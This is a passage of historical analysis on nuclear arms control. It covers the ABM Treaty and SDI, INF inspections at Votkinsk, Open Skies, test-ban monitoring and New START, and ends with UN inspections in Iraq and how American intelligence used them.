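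American negotiators openly linked the two agreements. On 9 May 1972 their chief, Gerard Smith, declared that if the two countries did not agree on more complete offensive limits within five years, the United States could have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. Without those further limits, the Soviet Union would have kept a permanent limit on American defences in return for a temporary freeze on offensive missiles. The Senate never approved the next offensive treaty, SALT II, yet the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for another two decades.

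Both agreements were bilateral, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately conceal anything from them. These could monitor silos and large radars from a distance because silos and radars stay in one place. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. The United States instead declared that it would consider such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

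### The laboratory dispute at Reykjavik

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. The programme was to study lasers and other advanced weapons, some of them in space. The Soviet government accused Reagan of trying to deprive it of the ability to retaliate. That August it proposed a treaty against space weapons and suspended its own anti-satellite tests, though Podvig thinks these steps mostly continued earlier diplomacy.

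In July 1985 Soviet leaders approved two large research programmes of their own on missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. One included Skif, a space-based laser project that had begun in 1976. According to Podvig, the Soviet defence industry used SDI to get money for projects it already had.

Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1993), the Soviet record of their last session, shows that their written proposals were close.

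| | Gorbachev | Reagan |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| First five years | Halve long-range nuclear weapons | Halve long-range nuclear weapons |
| Next five years | Eliminate the other half | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| Tests of space-based defences | In laboratories only | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate the next step | Either side may deploy defences |

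During the session they even agreed in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons within the ten years, but they could not agree on whether to confine tests of space-based missile defences to laboratories.

Reagan thought a defence would threaten nobody once the missiles were gone. He compared it to a gas mask, kept in case some "maniac" built missiles again, and offered to share the results of the research. Gorbachev did not believe the offer and pointed out that the United States would not even share milking machines (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006, *The Reykjavik File*).

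Gorbachev was mainly worried about the ten years in between, when the Soviet Union would be destroying its missiles while the United States tested a defence in space that it could deploy at the end. In the example above, 90 interceptors can stop 9 per cent of 1,000 warheads but 90 per cent of 100, so deep cuts make any given defence more dangerous to the side without one. Gorbachev said that if he went home with such a deal, people would call him a fool.

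Gorbachev would accept laboratory research but not tests in orbit, partly because of what each side could observe. He told Reagan that laboratory research was impossible to monitor anyway. Tests in orbit would be much easier to observe without inspectors, and they would come closer to a working weapon.

Reagan said his critics would accuse him of breaking his promise to the American people, and that agreeing to that one word would look like capitulation. The two governments also read the ABM Treaty differently. Reagan's administration argued that it allowed some tests of defences based on new technologies. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the Soviet demand would make the treaty stricter than its own terms. The treaty has no rule about laboratories, but it forbids developing or testing space-based systems and components, so it is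 difficult to see how it could allow the tests in orbit that Gorbachev wanted to prevent.

Each leader also doubted the other's good faith. Reagan brought up a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be near a country's border and face outwards, and this one met neither requirement.

The Soviet Union offered the United States a far larger limit in return than in 1972, but the United States still refused. One difference was that Laird had given up defences that Congress would not fund, whereas Reagan was personally committed to SDI and saw it as insurance that no Soviet promise could replace. To win a concession, a weaker state also has to offer a limit that the stronger government wants, and much of Reagan's government valued the Soviet offer less than he did. After the summit, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that eliminating ballistic missiles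 would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

### Why Moscow dropped the link

In February 1986 Gorbachev told Senator Edward Kennedy that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles even if SDI continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Eases 'Star Wars' Stand, Kennedy Reports* (1986). At Reykjavik he again made a deal on these missiles conditional on limits to SDI. By 30 October the Soviet leadership was considering whether to allow SDI tests in the air and at ground sites, but still not in space.

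Four months later he gave up the link for intermediate-range missiles. At a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, on 26 February 1987, he first said that the Soviet Union needed its SS-20 missiles "to delay the deployment of SDI", but by the end he had decided to "untie the package" (minutes in National Security Archive, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, 1987). That December he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but no new agreement restricted SDI.

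Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Soviet fear of SDI as a first-strike weapon had faded, partly because scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov doubted it would work. Trust had also grown after two summits. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Gorbachev had to sign a smaller treaty soon if he wanted a large one on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office. The Politburo also hoped to repair the damage to the Soviet Union's public image from resuming nuclear tests.

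Podvig adds that the Soviet Union had found cheaper ways to counter an American defence than building its own. Engineers proposed faster-burning engines, which would give an enemy less time to hit a rising missile. They also proposed decoys, and missile bodies that would rotate to spread a laser's heat. One design put eight second stages on the largest Soviet missile, so that a defence would face many targets early in the flight. Most of these measures used proven technology.

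The measures can explain only part of the change, because Soviet leaders reviewed the full programme in July 1987, five months after untying the package, although work on some of its projects had begun by 1984. The programme probably did more to make Soviet leaders comfortable with the December treaty than to cause the February decision. The Soviet Union never put the measures in place, mainly because it had planned them in case arms reductions failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

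Podvig's documents show that Moscow refused to make its main concession when it was more afraid of SDI, then made it as that fear was easing. This fits poorly with some historians' view that SDI forced the Soviet Union to make concessions because it could not keep up. A state becomes less interested in limiting a stronger rival's technology once it believes it can defeat that technology at a reasonable price.

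### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

By the late 1990s, many of the Americans who had seen the ABM Treaty as a way to gain time thought the technology was ready. They also worried about missiles from smaller states such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the treaty to permit more defences, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

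Russia had little to offer the United States in return for keeping the ABM Treaty. In 1972 the Soviet Union was building launchers faster than the United States and could promise to stop. Thirty years later Russia was struggling to maintain its arsenal, which was likely to shrink with or without a deal. Bush could therefore expect most of the benefit of a limit on offensive weapons without giving up missile defences.

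Russia had one limit it could abandon in response. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, a ban the United States had long wanted.

The United States then built a modest defence against long-range missiles, with 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California by the end of 2017, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed. But they were meant to protect the whole country, which the treaty had forbidden, and the United States was now free to add more. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. One was a warhead that glides and manoeuvres on its way to the target. Podvig describes a Soviet project for a gliding warhead, Albatros,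 that dates from February 1987.

### A ban on weapons in space

China had more to fear from a small American missile defence than Russia did, because only a few dozen of its missiles could reach the United States. On 12 February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. The treaty would have forbidden states to place weapons in space, or to use or threaten force against objects there. The ban on placing weapons would have covered interceptors in orbit and so restored part of the ABM Treaty. Russia and China submitted a revised version in June 2014.

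The United States rejected both drafts, objecting in part that they included no means of verification, leaving that to a possible later agreement. Verification is difficult because a satellite built to repair or inspect other satellites can look much like one built to damage them. Inspectors could examine satellites before launch, but they might learn how a rival's spy satellites worked, which is another example of the transparency–security trade-off.

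This objection has merit, but the United States accepted a ban on space-based missile defences in 1972 without inspections. Such defences were still a distant prospect, and a full-scale system would have needed visible tests. By 2008 they were more plausible, and the draft covered many more kinds of weapon.

The United States also objected that the drafts did not ban developing or storing space weapons on the ground, so a state could prepare them legally and then launch them in a breakout. It objected too that the drafts did not ban missiles fired from the ground at satellites. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in January 2007, creating thousands of pieces of debris. The United States shot down a failing satellite from a ship eight days after Russia and China presented the first draft.

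The draft treaties would therefore have restricted the American lead in space technology while leaving China and Russia their cheapest means of attacking it. An American proposal favoured the United States instead. In April 2022, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and asked other countries to do the same. It had already shown that it could destroy satellites this way, and the promise did not restrict space-based interceptors. Russia and China voted against a UN resolution supporting the idea.

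Neither proposal on its own gave the other side much reason to agree. A treaty combining the two would be more like the exchange of 1972. The United States would accept a limit on weapons in orbit, and Russia and China would accept one on weapons aimed at satellites from the ground. Verification would still be difficult, since a missile-defence interceptor can also hit a satellite in low orbit.

### Golden Dome

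On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defence for the United States, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. The United States had previously aimed to defend its homeland against small attacks, such as one from North Korea, and to deter Russia and China by threatening retaliation. The order called for a defence against missiles from those larger powers too. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be working within about three years.

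It may be much less capable than that suggests. Because interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, only a few are close enough to a given launch site at any moment, so a defence needs many in orbit for each missile it is meant to stop. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a space-based system able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. An attacker could overwhelm such a system by launching more missiles at once.

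In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the programme deeply destabilising and complained that the United States was rejecting the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. They again called for a treaty to keep weapons out of space. That September, Putin offered to keep to the limits of the last American–Russian treaty on long-range weapons for a year after it expired, if the United States did the same. He added that Russia would watch American plans for interceptors in space, which could undo the arrangement. No formal agreement followed, and once the treaty expired, the two countries no longer had treaty limits on either missile defences or long-range weapons, both of which they had agreed to limit in 1972.

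Russia has continued to develop weapons meant to get around missile defences. In October 2025 Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which follows a ballistic path. China's warhead build-up began well before Golden Dome and may have had other causes.

China's larger arsenal could give it something to trade. In 2002 it had few missiles to limit, but the United States now wants a ceiling on Chinese warheads, and China wants one on American interceptors, above all those in orbit. For such an exchange, China would have to accept the kind of numerical limit it has always refused, and the United States would have to restrict a programme its president has promised to build. Without a deal, new American interceptors give China a reason to add warheads, which in turn gives the United States a reason to want more interceptors.

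## What states learn from shared monitoring

The United States and the Soviet Union checked the 1972 limits with their own satellites and sensors. Later arrangements added inspections, overflights and international sensor networks, which can give a state facts it could not have gathered alone. If gaining information is an important motive, weaker states should want such arrangements partly for those facts. We can test this against four cases: the INF Treaty of 1987, the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, the sensor network built for the 1996 test ban, and New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

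### Why Washington dropped "anytime, anywhere"

Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles covered by the INF Treaty travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore demanded the right to inspect almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study its other weapons too.

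The United States made a similar proposal in March 1987. Under its terms, 200 Soviet inspectors would have been sent to between six and 14 American facilities, with an equivalent American presence in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987). Each side could also have inspected other suspicious sites, with no right of refusal for the host. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that this time Moscow accepted the principle, which surprised the Americans.

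Now that Soviet inspectors could actually come, American officials reexamined their own proposal. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted it because they feared the Soviets might agree. Coe and Vaynman write that American officials wanted to protect stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, among other things, and that the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

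In August 1987 the United States cut back its demands for verifying the missile treaty. Officials explained that Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate these missiles, whereas the earlier plan had let each side keep 100 warheads. A total ban is easier to police because a single missile in the open is a violation. This argument is reasonable, but it was not the only reason. *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried the Soviets would use verification to acquire American technology. That December Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said that only anytime, anywhere inspections offered any hope of guaranteeing that no missile was hidden, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in America's interests. His speech is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee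 on Intelligence* (1988).

Nitze thought the United States could accept the uncertainty. The Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but American intelligence would notice if it tested them, trained crews or maintained their bases. Any missiles that stayed hidden would therefore be untested, with untrained crews, and of little use.

The United States was the weaker state in this class of missile, and destroyed 846 under the treaty while the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. As in the 1950s, it also stood to learn more from inspections because the Soviet Union was the more closed society. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, used this argument to support inspections. Walter Slocombe, who had worked on arms control under President Carter, thought inspections were overrated but agreed that they gave the Soviets "almost nothing".

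### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned new production as well as existing missiles. The production ban was hard to verify at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, where a factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history, distinguishes them by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

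Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but could not go inside.

1. Inspectors weighed and measured outgoing railcars to find any that could hold an SS-20.
2. They moved a missile-carrying railcar through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.
3. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and have its canister opened, so that they could see whether an SS-20 was inside.

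The treaty eased the trade-off between transparency and security by letting inspectors learn that a missile's second stage was 20 centimetres too long to be an SS-20 without learning how the rest of the SS-25 worked. Coe and Vaynman credit the United States with the sensor, but according to the official history, Soviet negotiators proposed it.

Inspections that opened only eight canisters a year were best at catching cheating on a scale that might matter militarily. Suppose 80 missiles left the factory each year. If one was a disguised SS-20, there would be a 10 per cent chance of it being among the eight opened. If 20 were disguised, the chance of catching at least one would be about 91 per cent.

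CargoScan was ready in January 1990, but the Soviet side objected to its safety, its operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes. In March, three railcars carrying missiles left the factory unscanned. The inspectors opened the canister in the first, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to Moscow. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, experts from both countries spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes, and the machine was working by the end of the month. The history does not explain the objection to the tape storage, but the Soviet side may have been concerned about what the Americans could keep and study later.

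The treaty also made each government declare the number, location and technical characteristics of its missiles. This helped show how many missiles the other side had, which satellites had left uncertain. A newspaper article in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech reports that the Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s and that American officials argued over a higher estimate from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Inspectors could count the declared missiles but not prove that there were no others.

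Soviet inspectors learned less from the arrangement than American inspectors did. They watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that until 1987 had made motors for a banned American missile. The United States no longer assembled anything that looked like a banned missile, and it opened Magna to reciprocate.

### Who needed Open Skies?

In May 1989, President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea of mutual overflights. NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in February 1990, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. NATO members, former Warsaw Pact countries and several former Soviet republics signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, and it took effect in January 2002. The treaty limited no weapons, so it did not restrict a capability in which some members were weaker, but members differed in how much they could already observe without it.

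The treaty gave each country a quota of flights it had to accept every year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* lists 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. Countries didn't have to use all the flights available to them. The first distribution assigned 28 flights over Russia and Belarus but only four over the United States, all to be flown by Russia and Belarus, since America's allies had little reason to photograph it.

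The cameras on Open Skies flights could show details as small as 30 centimetres, enough to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) points out that commercial satellites already offered 25-centimetre resolution. An observing country had to give at least 72 hours' notice before it arrived and submit its route at least 24 hours before take-off, so the host usually had time to move anything mobile it wanted to hide.

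The treaty's rule on sharing images was more unusual. The observing country gave the host a copy of everything it collected, so the host learned what its visitors had photographed. Any other member could buy a copy. Governments could discuss these pictures openly, which they could rarely do with pictures from spy satellites.

The pictures themselves added little for the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2017) recalls that when the country signed, most analysts expected almost nothing that satellites did not already provide. Small and medium-sized European states had more to gain. Davis explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that most members had limited or no access to satellites, and that the flights let them collect intelligence independently. Aircraft could also avoid some of the problems that clouds and fixed orbits cause for satellites.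 Without the flights, a country that had no satellites could ask an ally for pictures, but it would have to accept the ally's selection.

Members sometimes went without this information for political reasons. The Berlin research group BITS (2018) reports that in May 2014 Russia offered to let other members photograph Crimea as part of missions over Russia, but they refused because they did not recognise its annexation.

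### American complaints and the two withdrawals

In 2016 American military and intelligence officials objected to Russia's plan to use digital cameras on its Open Skies flights over the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the change from film added no new capability, and that a commission of all the treaty's members had to certify any new equipment. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo alleged that Russia appeared to use the images to plan attacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*.

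Roads, dams and power stations are easy to find in commercial satellite images, so the flights probably added little to Russia's ability to attack them. The United States had originally proposed the flights, but its complaint now resembled Khrushchev's in 1955.

Other American complaints concerned Russia's restrictions on flights over its own territory:

| American complaint | Russia's explanation |
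|---|---|
| From 2010, no flights within 10 km of the border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia | The regions were independent states outside the treaty |
| From 2014, a limit of 500 km on flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania | A Polish flight had endangered civil aviation |
| In 2019, refusal of an American–Canadian flight over a large military exercise | Flight safety; the United States had turned down another time |

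In 2017 the United States imposed restrictions of its own, limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight accommodation for Russian crews at two air bases. In 2018 the dispute over Georgia prevented agreement on quotas, and no regular flights took place. Russia did allow a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad in February 2020, which suggests that the dispute over flights there was negotiable.

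The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. Twelve European countries had said beforehand that they shared its concerns about Russia but would keep implementing the treaty because it had "a clear added value". A group of retired commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia could still watch American forces in Europe, while American planes could no longer fly over Russia.

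Russia similarly worried that NATO members might pass their pictures to Washington. It wanted written assurances that they would not, but did not get satisfactory ones. In January 2021 it announced that it would leave too, complaining that Washington had not supported its proposals to keep the treaty viable (The Moscow Times, 2021). Russia left that December. The remaining members can still photograph one another, but they had wanted the flights mainly to see Russia.

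### A shared network for detecting nuclear tests

The organisation preparing for the test ban to take effect runs a worldwide monitoring network from Vienna. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories, about nine in ten of which are operating.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Tremors in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound waves in the air |
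| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive gases |

Every country that has signed the treaty can receive the raw data and the Vienna centre's analysis, even if it has no stations of its own. China benefited from this rule. It signed in 1996, but the organisation did not certify a station on Chinese territory until late 2016.

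North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network's seismic stations detected all of them. More than 20 stations recorded the first, on 9 October 2006, when the network was far from complete, and signatories had an estimate of its time, place and size within about two hours. The first test had a magnitude of 4.1 and the sixth, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, so its seismic waves were about 100 times as large.

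Seismic waves can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but only radioactive material proves that an explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's 2006 test, winds carried the radioactive gas xenon-133 to a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, which detected it about two weeks later. The network found no radioactive gas from the 2009 test. In 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the explosion, and the proportions of two forms of the gas fitted the date of the test. Those proportions could not show whether North Korea had used uranium or plutonium.

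The United States did not depend on the network, because one of its aircraft collected radioactive debris two days after the 2006 test, well before the gas reached Yellowknife. Other countries could detect tremors of this size with ordinary earthquake stations, but few could search the air for traces of a bomb. The network gave them that ability, along with evidence that did not come from American intelligence. But inspectors still can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

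### What New START revealed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, counting each bomber as one warhead. The two sides were close to parity. In September 2022, when they last exchanged full data, the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia declared 1,549. Russia had fewer deployed missiles and bombers, with 540 to the United States' 659.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots. The two governments exchanged figures for their forces twice a year. They also gave every missile and bomber its own identification number and notified each other when one moved or changed status, which produced about 2,000 messages a year.

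At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and their hosts removed its nose cone. The inspectors then counted the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. As at Votkinsk, they learned one narrow fact and as little else as possible. Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. If they show 100 silos for missiles that can carry up to three warheads each, the total could be anywhere from 100 to 300. Random inspections made it risky to declare a false number.

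The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, though it promised to respect the limits. Chatham House, a British think tank, attributes the suspension to Russia's wish to keep American inspectors out. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases after helping Ukraine attack them with drones. His complaint was an example of the transparency–security trade-off during a war. The United States then withheld its own data and most notifications.

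New START expired on 5 February 2026. Each country can still watch the other's silos, submarine ports and airfields from space, but it no longer has the right to learn how many warheads a particular missile carries or which missile has moved where. Each country's estimates of the other's forces will probably become less accurate, since the last inspections took place in early 2020.

Putin's September 2025 offer to keep the limits for another year did not include inspections or data exchanges. Chatham House thinks his main motive was to avoid an expensive arms race while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. If so, he wanted American restraint and was willing to do without the information.

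### Why some agreements are closely monitored

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some have intrusive inspections while others rely on little more than each state's own reports. She attributes the difference to uncertainty about whether a rival intends to comply, especially after political change in the rival's country. New leaders or public unrest make other governments less sure of their earlier beliefs.

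Greater uncertainty about a rival can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that trusted each other may have relied on informal restraint. When they become less sure of each other, they sign a lightly monitored treaty as insurance, which Vaynman calls hedging. States that expected a rival to cheat would have signed nothing. When political change gives them some hope that the rival might comply, they may take a chance on a treaty if it includes intensive monitoring. She calls this risking.

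An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without monitoring, 10 with light monitoring, and nothing with intensive monitoring, which lets the state respond in time. Light monitoring subtracts 1 from the state's payoff, and intensive monitoring subtracts 4, including the harm from the secrets it exposes. No deal is worth 0.

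| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8 | 5.5 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 4 | Lightly monitored treaty |
| 55% | −6.5 | −2 | 0.5 | Intensively monitored treaty |
| 90% | −17 | −9 | −3 | No deal |

A state that becomes less trusting moves from the first row to the second, and one that becomes less suspicious moves from the fourth to the third.

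The INF Treaty fits the second path. Vaynman describes Reagan's advisers meeting him in a Miami hotel in September 1987, still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers were studying how far scandal and election losses had weakened Reagan. Open Skies fits too. According to a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Soviet Union agreed to open all its territory to overflights in November 1991, three months after a failed coup against Gorbachev. But political upheaval is so common that one can usually find some before any treaty. Upheaval also doesn't explain what a government wants from the treaty once it decides to take the risk.

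In Vaynman's theory, monitoring is a burden that states accept to detect cheating. The theory applies in the same way whether a state is ahead of its rival or behind, and in either case the state would have no reason to sign a treaty just to see more of its rival.

### Did any state join in order to learn?

American records from the late 1980s come close to stating outright the motive of limiting a stronger rival. In White House minutes of February 1988, in the files of the CIA (1988), Secretary of State George Shultz favored a possible treaty on long-range weapons for the limits it would set. He said the Soviets were "a lot better than we are" at producing and deploying ballistic missiles, because Congress blocked American ones, so equal limits would benefit the United States. He also treated inspections as something to weigh against the country's own security.

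The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty mainly for political reasons, as Yakovlev's advice to Gorbachev showed. Coe and Vaynman find that Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspectors after deciding that the military was mostly hiding its own waste and incompetence, so inspections would do them less harm than they had thought. Gorbachev offered even deeper inspections than the Americans wanted. Soviet documents link his flexibility to his hope for a larger treaty on long-range weapons, although the offer alone might suggest curiosity about American forces.

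The Open Skies talks offer better evidence for the information motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Back Bush Idea of Unarmed Air Surveillance* (1990) reported that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze wanted every country to have an equal number of flights and to share what they found. His deputy, Viktor Karpov, also pressed for common sensors. The Soviet Union was behind the West in electronics, so shared images would have given it pictures as good as anyone's. Common sensors would also have stopped NATO from using better cameras over Soviet territory, so the demand could have been defensive. These demands show only what the Soviet Union wanted from the flights once it had entered the talks, which it did in response to an American proposal.

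Countries without satellites had the clearest reason to join Open Skies for the information. A 1991 US Office of Technology Assessment report, republished by The Black Vault, noted that these countries were interested in mutual overflights, but described their aim as building confidence with their neighbours. NATO also had a political purpose. In its statement on Open Skies, NATO (1989) called a country's willingness to accept overflights "a highly significant political act".

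None of these records shows a weaker state joining a treaty mainly to learn about a stronger rival. The information was valuable, but governments usually treated it as a way to check compliance with a limit or as a benefit of an agreement they wanted for other reasons. This conclusion is less certain for the Soviet Union and Russia than for the United States, because far more of the American files are open and a government that signed a treaty to gather intelligence would have good reason to keep the relevant papers secret.

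## When inspections inform the stronger side: Iraq and Iran

UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons for more than seven years after the 1991 Gulf War, and nobody inspected the United States in return. Iraq was weaker than the United States in both conventional forces and nuclear weapons, so any military secrets that leaked from the inspections would help the stronger side. Iran has a similar problem. It has no nuclear weapons and agreed to admit inspectors to show that it isn't making any, but the United States and Israel have since bombed some of the sites it opened.

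The UN Security Council imposed this arrangement on Iraq as a condition of the ceasefire, whereas Japan had chosen the Washington treaty. The Council kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq could convince its members that it had disarmed.

### What the inspectors could demand

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this. It gave the job of ending Iraq's nuclear weapons programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. That August it demanded that Iraq give both bodies "immediate, unconditional, and unrestricted access".

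Iraq cheated from the start. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the American government after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had declared only part of its missile and chemical programmes and had tried to hide the nuclear and biological ones. In July 1991, surprised by how thorough the inspectors were, Saddam Hussein ordered the secret destruction of many undeclared weapons. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it later had little evidence that the weapons were gone. One of Saddam's advisers thought the order did Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

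In August 1995 Husayn Kamil, the son-in-law who had run Saddam's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraqi officials led the inspectors to boxes of hidden weapons documents on Kamil's chicken farm. Someone had thrown dirt over the boxes to suggest that they had been there for years. UNSCOM concluded that the regime's most senior members had directed the concealment, and began searching for documents at sites linked to them.

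### Why Iraq blocked some sites and not others

The new targets included the Special Security Organization, which had helped hide weapons but also guarded Saddam and his palaces. To find out whether it was still hiding anything, inspectors had to search its offices and question its staff, but doing so would also show them how it protected him. The palaces posed the same problem, because they were large enough to conceal weapons work and Saddam lived in them.

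During the inspections, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, find that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security. They argue that Iraq resisted to protect the regime, and that resisting would have made sense even if Iraq had no weapons left to hide.

Recordings of Saddam's meetings with senior officials, captured after the invasion, support this. In them, the officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. These private conversations are better evidence than Iraq's public complaints, which were partly meant to win sympathy abroad.

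A former senior official told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam believed inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. In late 1998 he refused to let them into a Ba'ath Party headquarters for that reason and, according to this official, had nothing to hide there. That December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Arkin (1999) reports in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that Saddam's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad were one of the principal targets on the first evening. The choice of target makes Saddam's fear look reasonable, though it doesn't show that inspectors had supplied the location.

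Iraq had reasons other than regime security for some refusals. Security officers hid records of prisoners and human rights abuses, and Iraq's arms industry hid illegal purchases of conventional weapons. In July 1998 inspectors found an air force document about chemical weapons used in the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials seized it from the chief inspector's hands. Iraq feared that Iran would use such records to sue for compensation.

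### What American intelligence did with the inspections

According to American and UN officials cited in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), the United States monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial receivers and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, but the forces sending the messages also protected Saddam.

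Scott Ritter, an American who led some inspections, said his team would throw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. In his account, republished by Global Policy Forum, the United States took over the system in April 1998 with the approval of UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler. By July the system was largely automatic. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* cites a report that the data went by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which sent only some of it back to UNSCOM.

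Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, described a second operation, in which American agents had joined the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The evidence for these claims varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inspectors installed equipment to intercept Iraqi security messages | The Clinton administration confirmed it |
| American agents used the teams as cover without telling UNSCOM | American government employees and documents, according to the Washington Post; the administration would not comment |
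| The intercepts helped American efforts to undermine Saddam | The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, found the evidence convincing, according to his confidants |
| The CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters | Reports that Koblentz collected |

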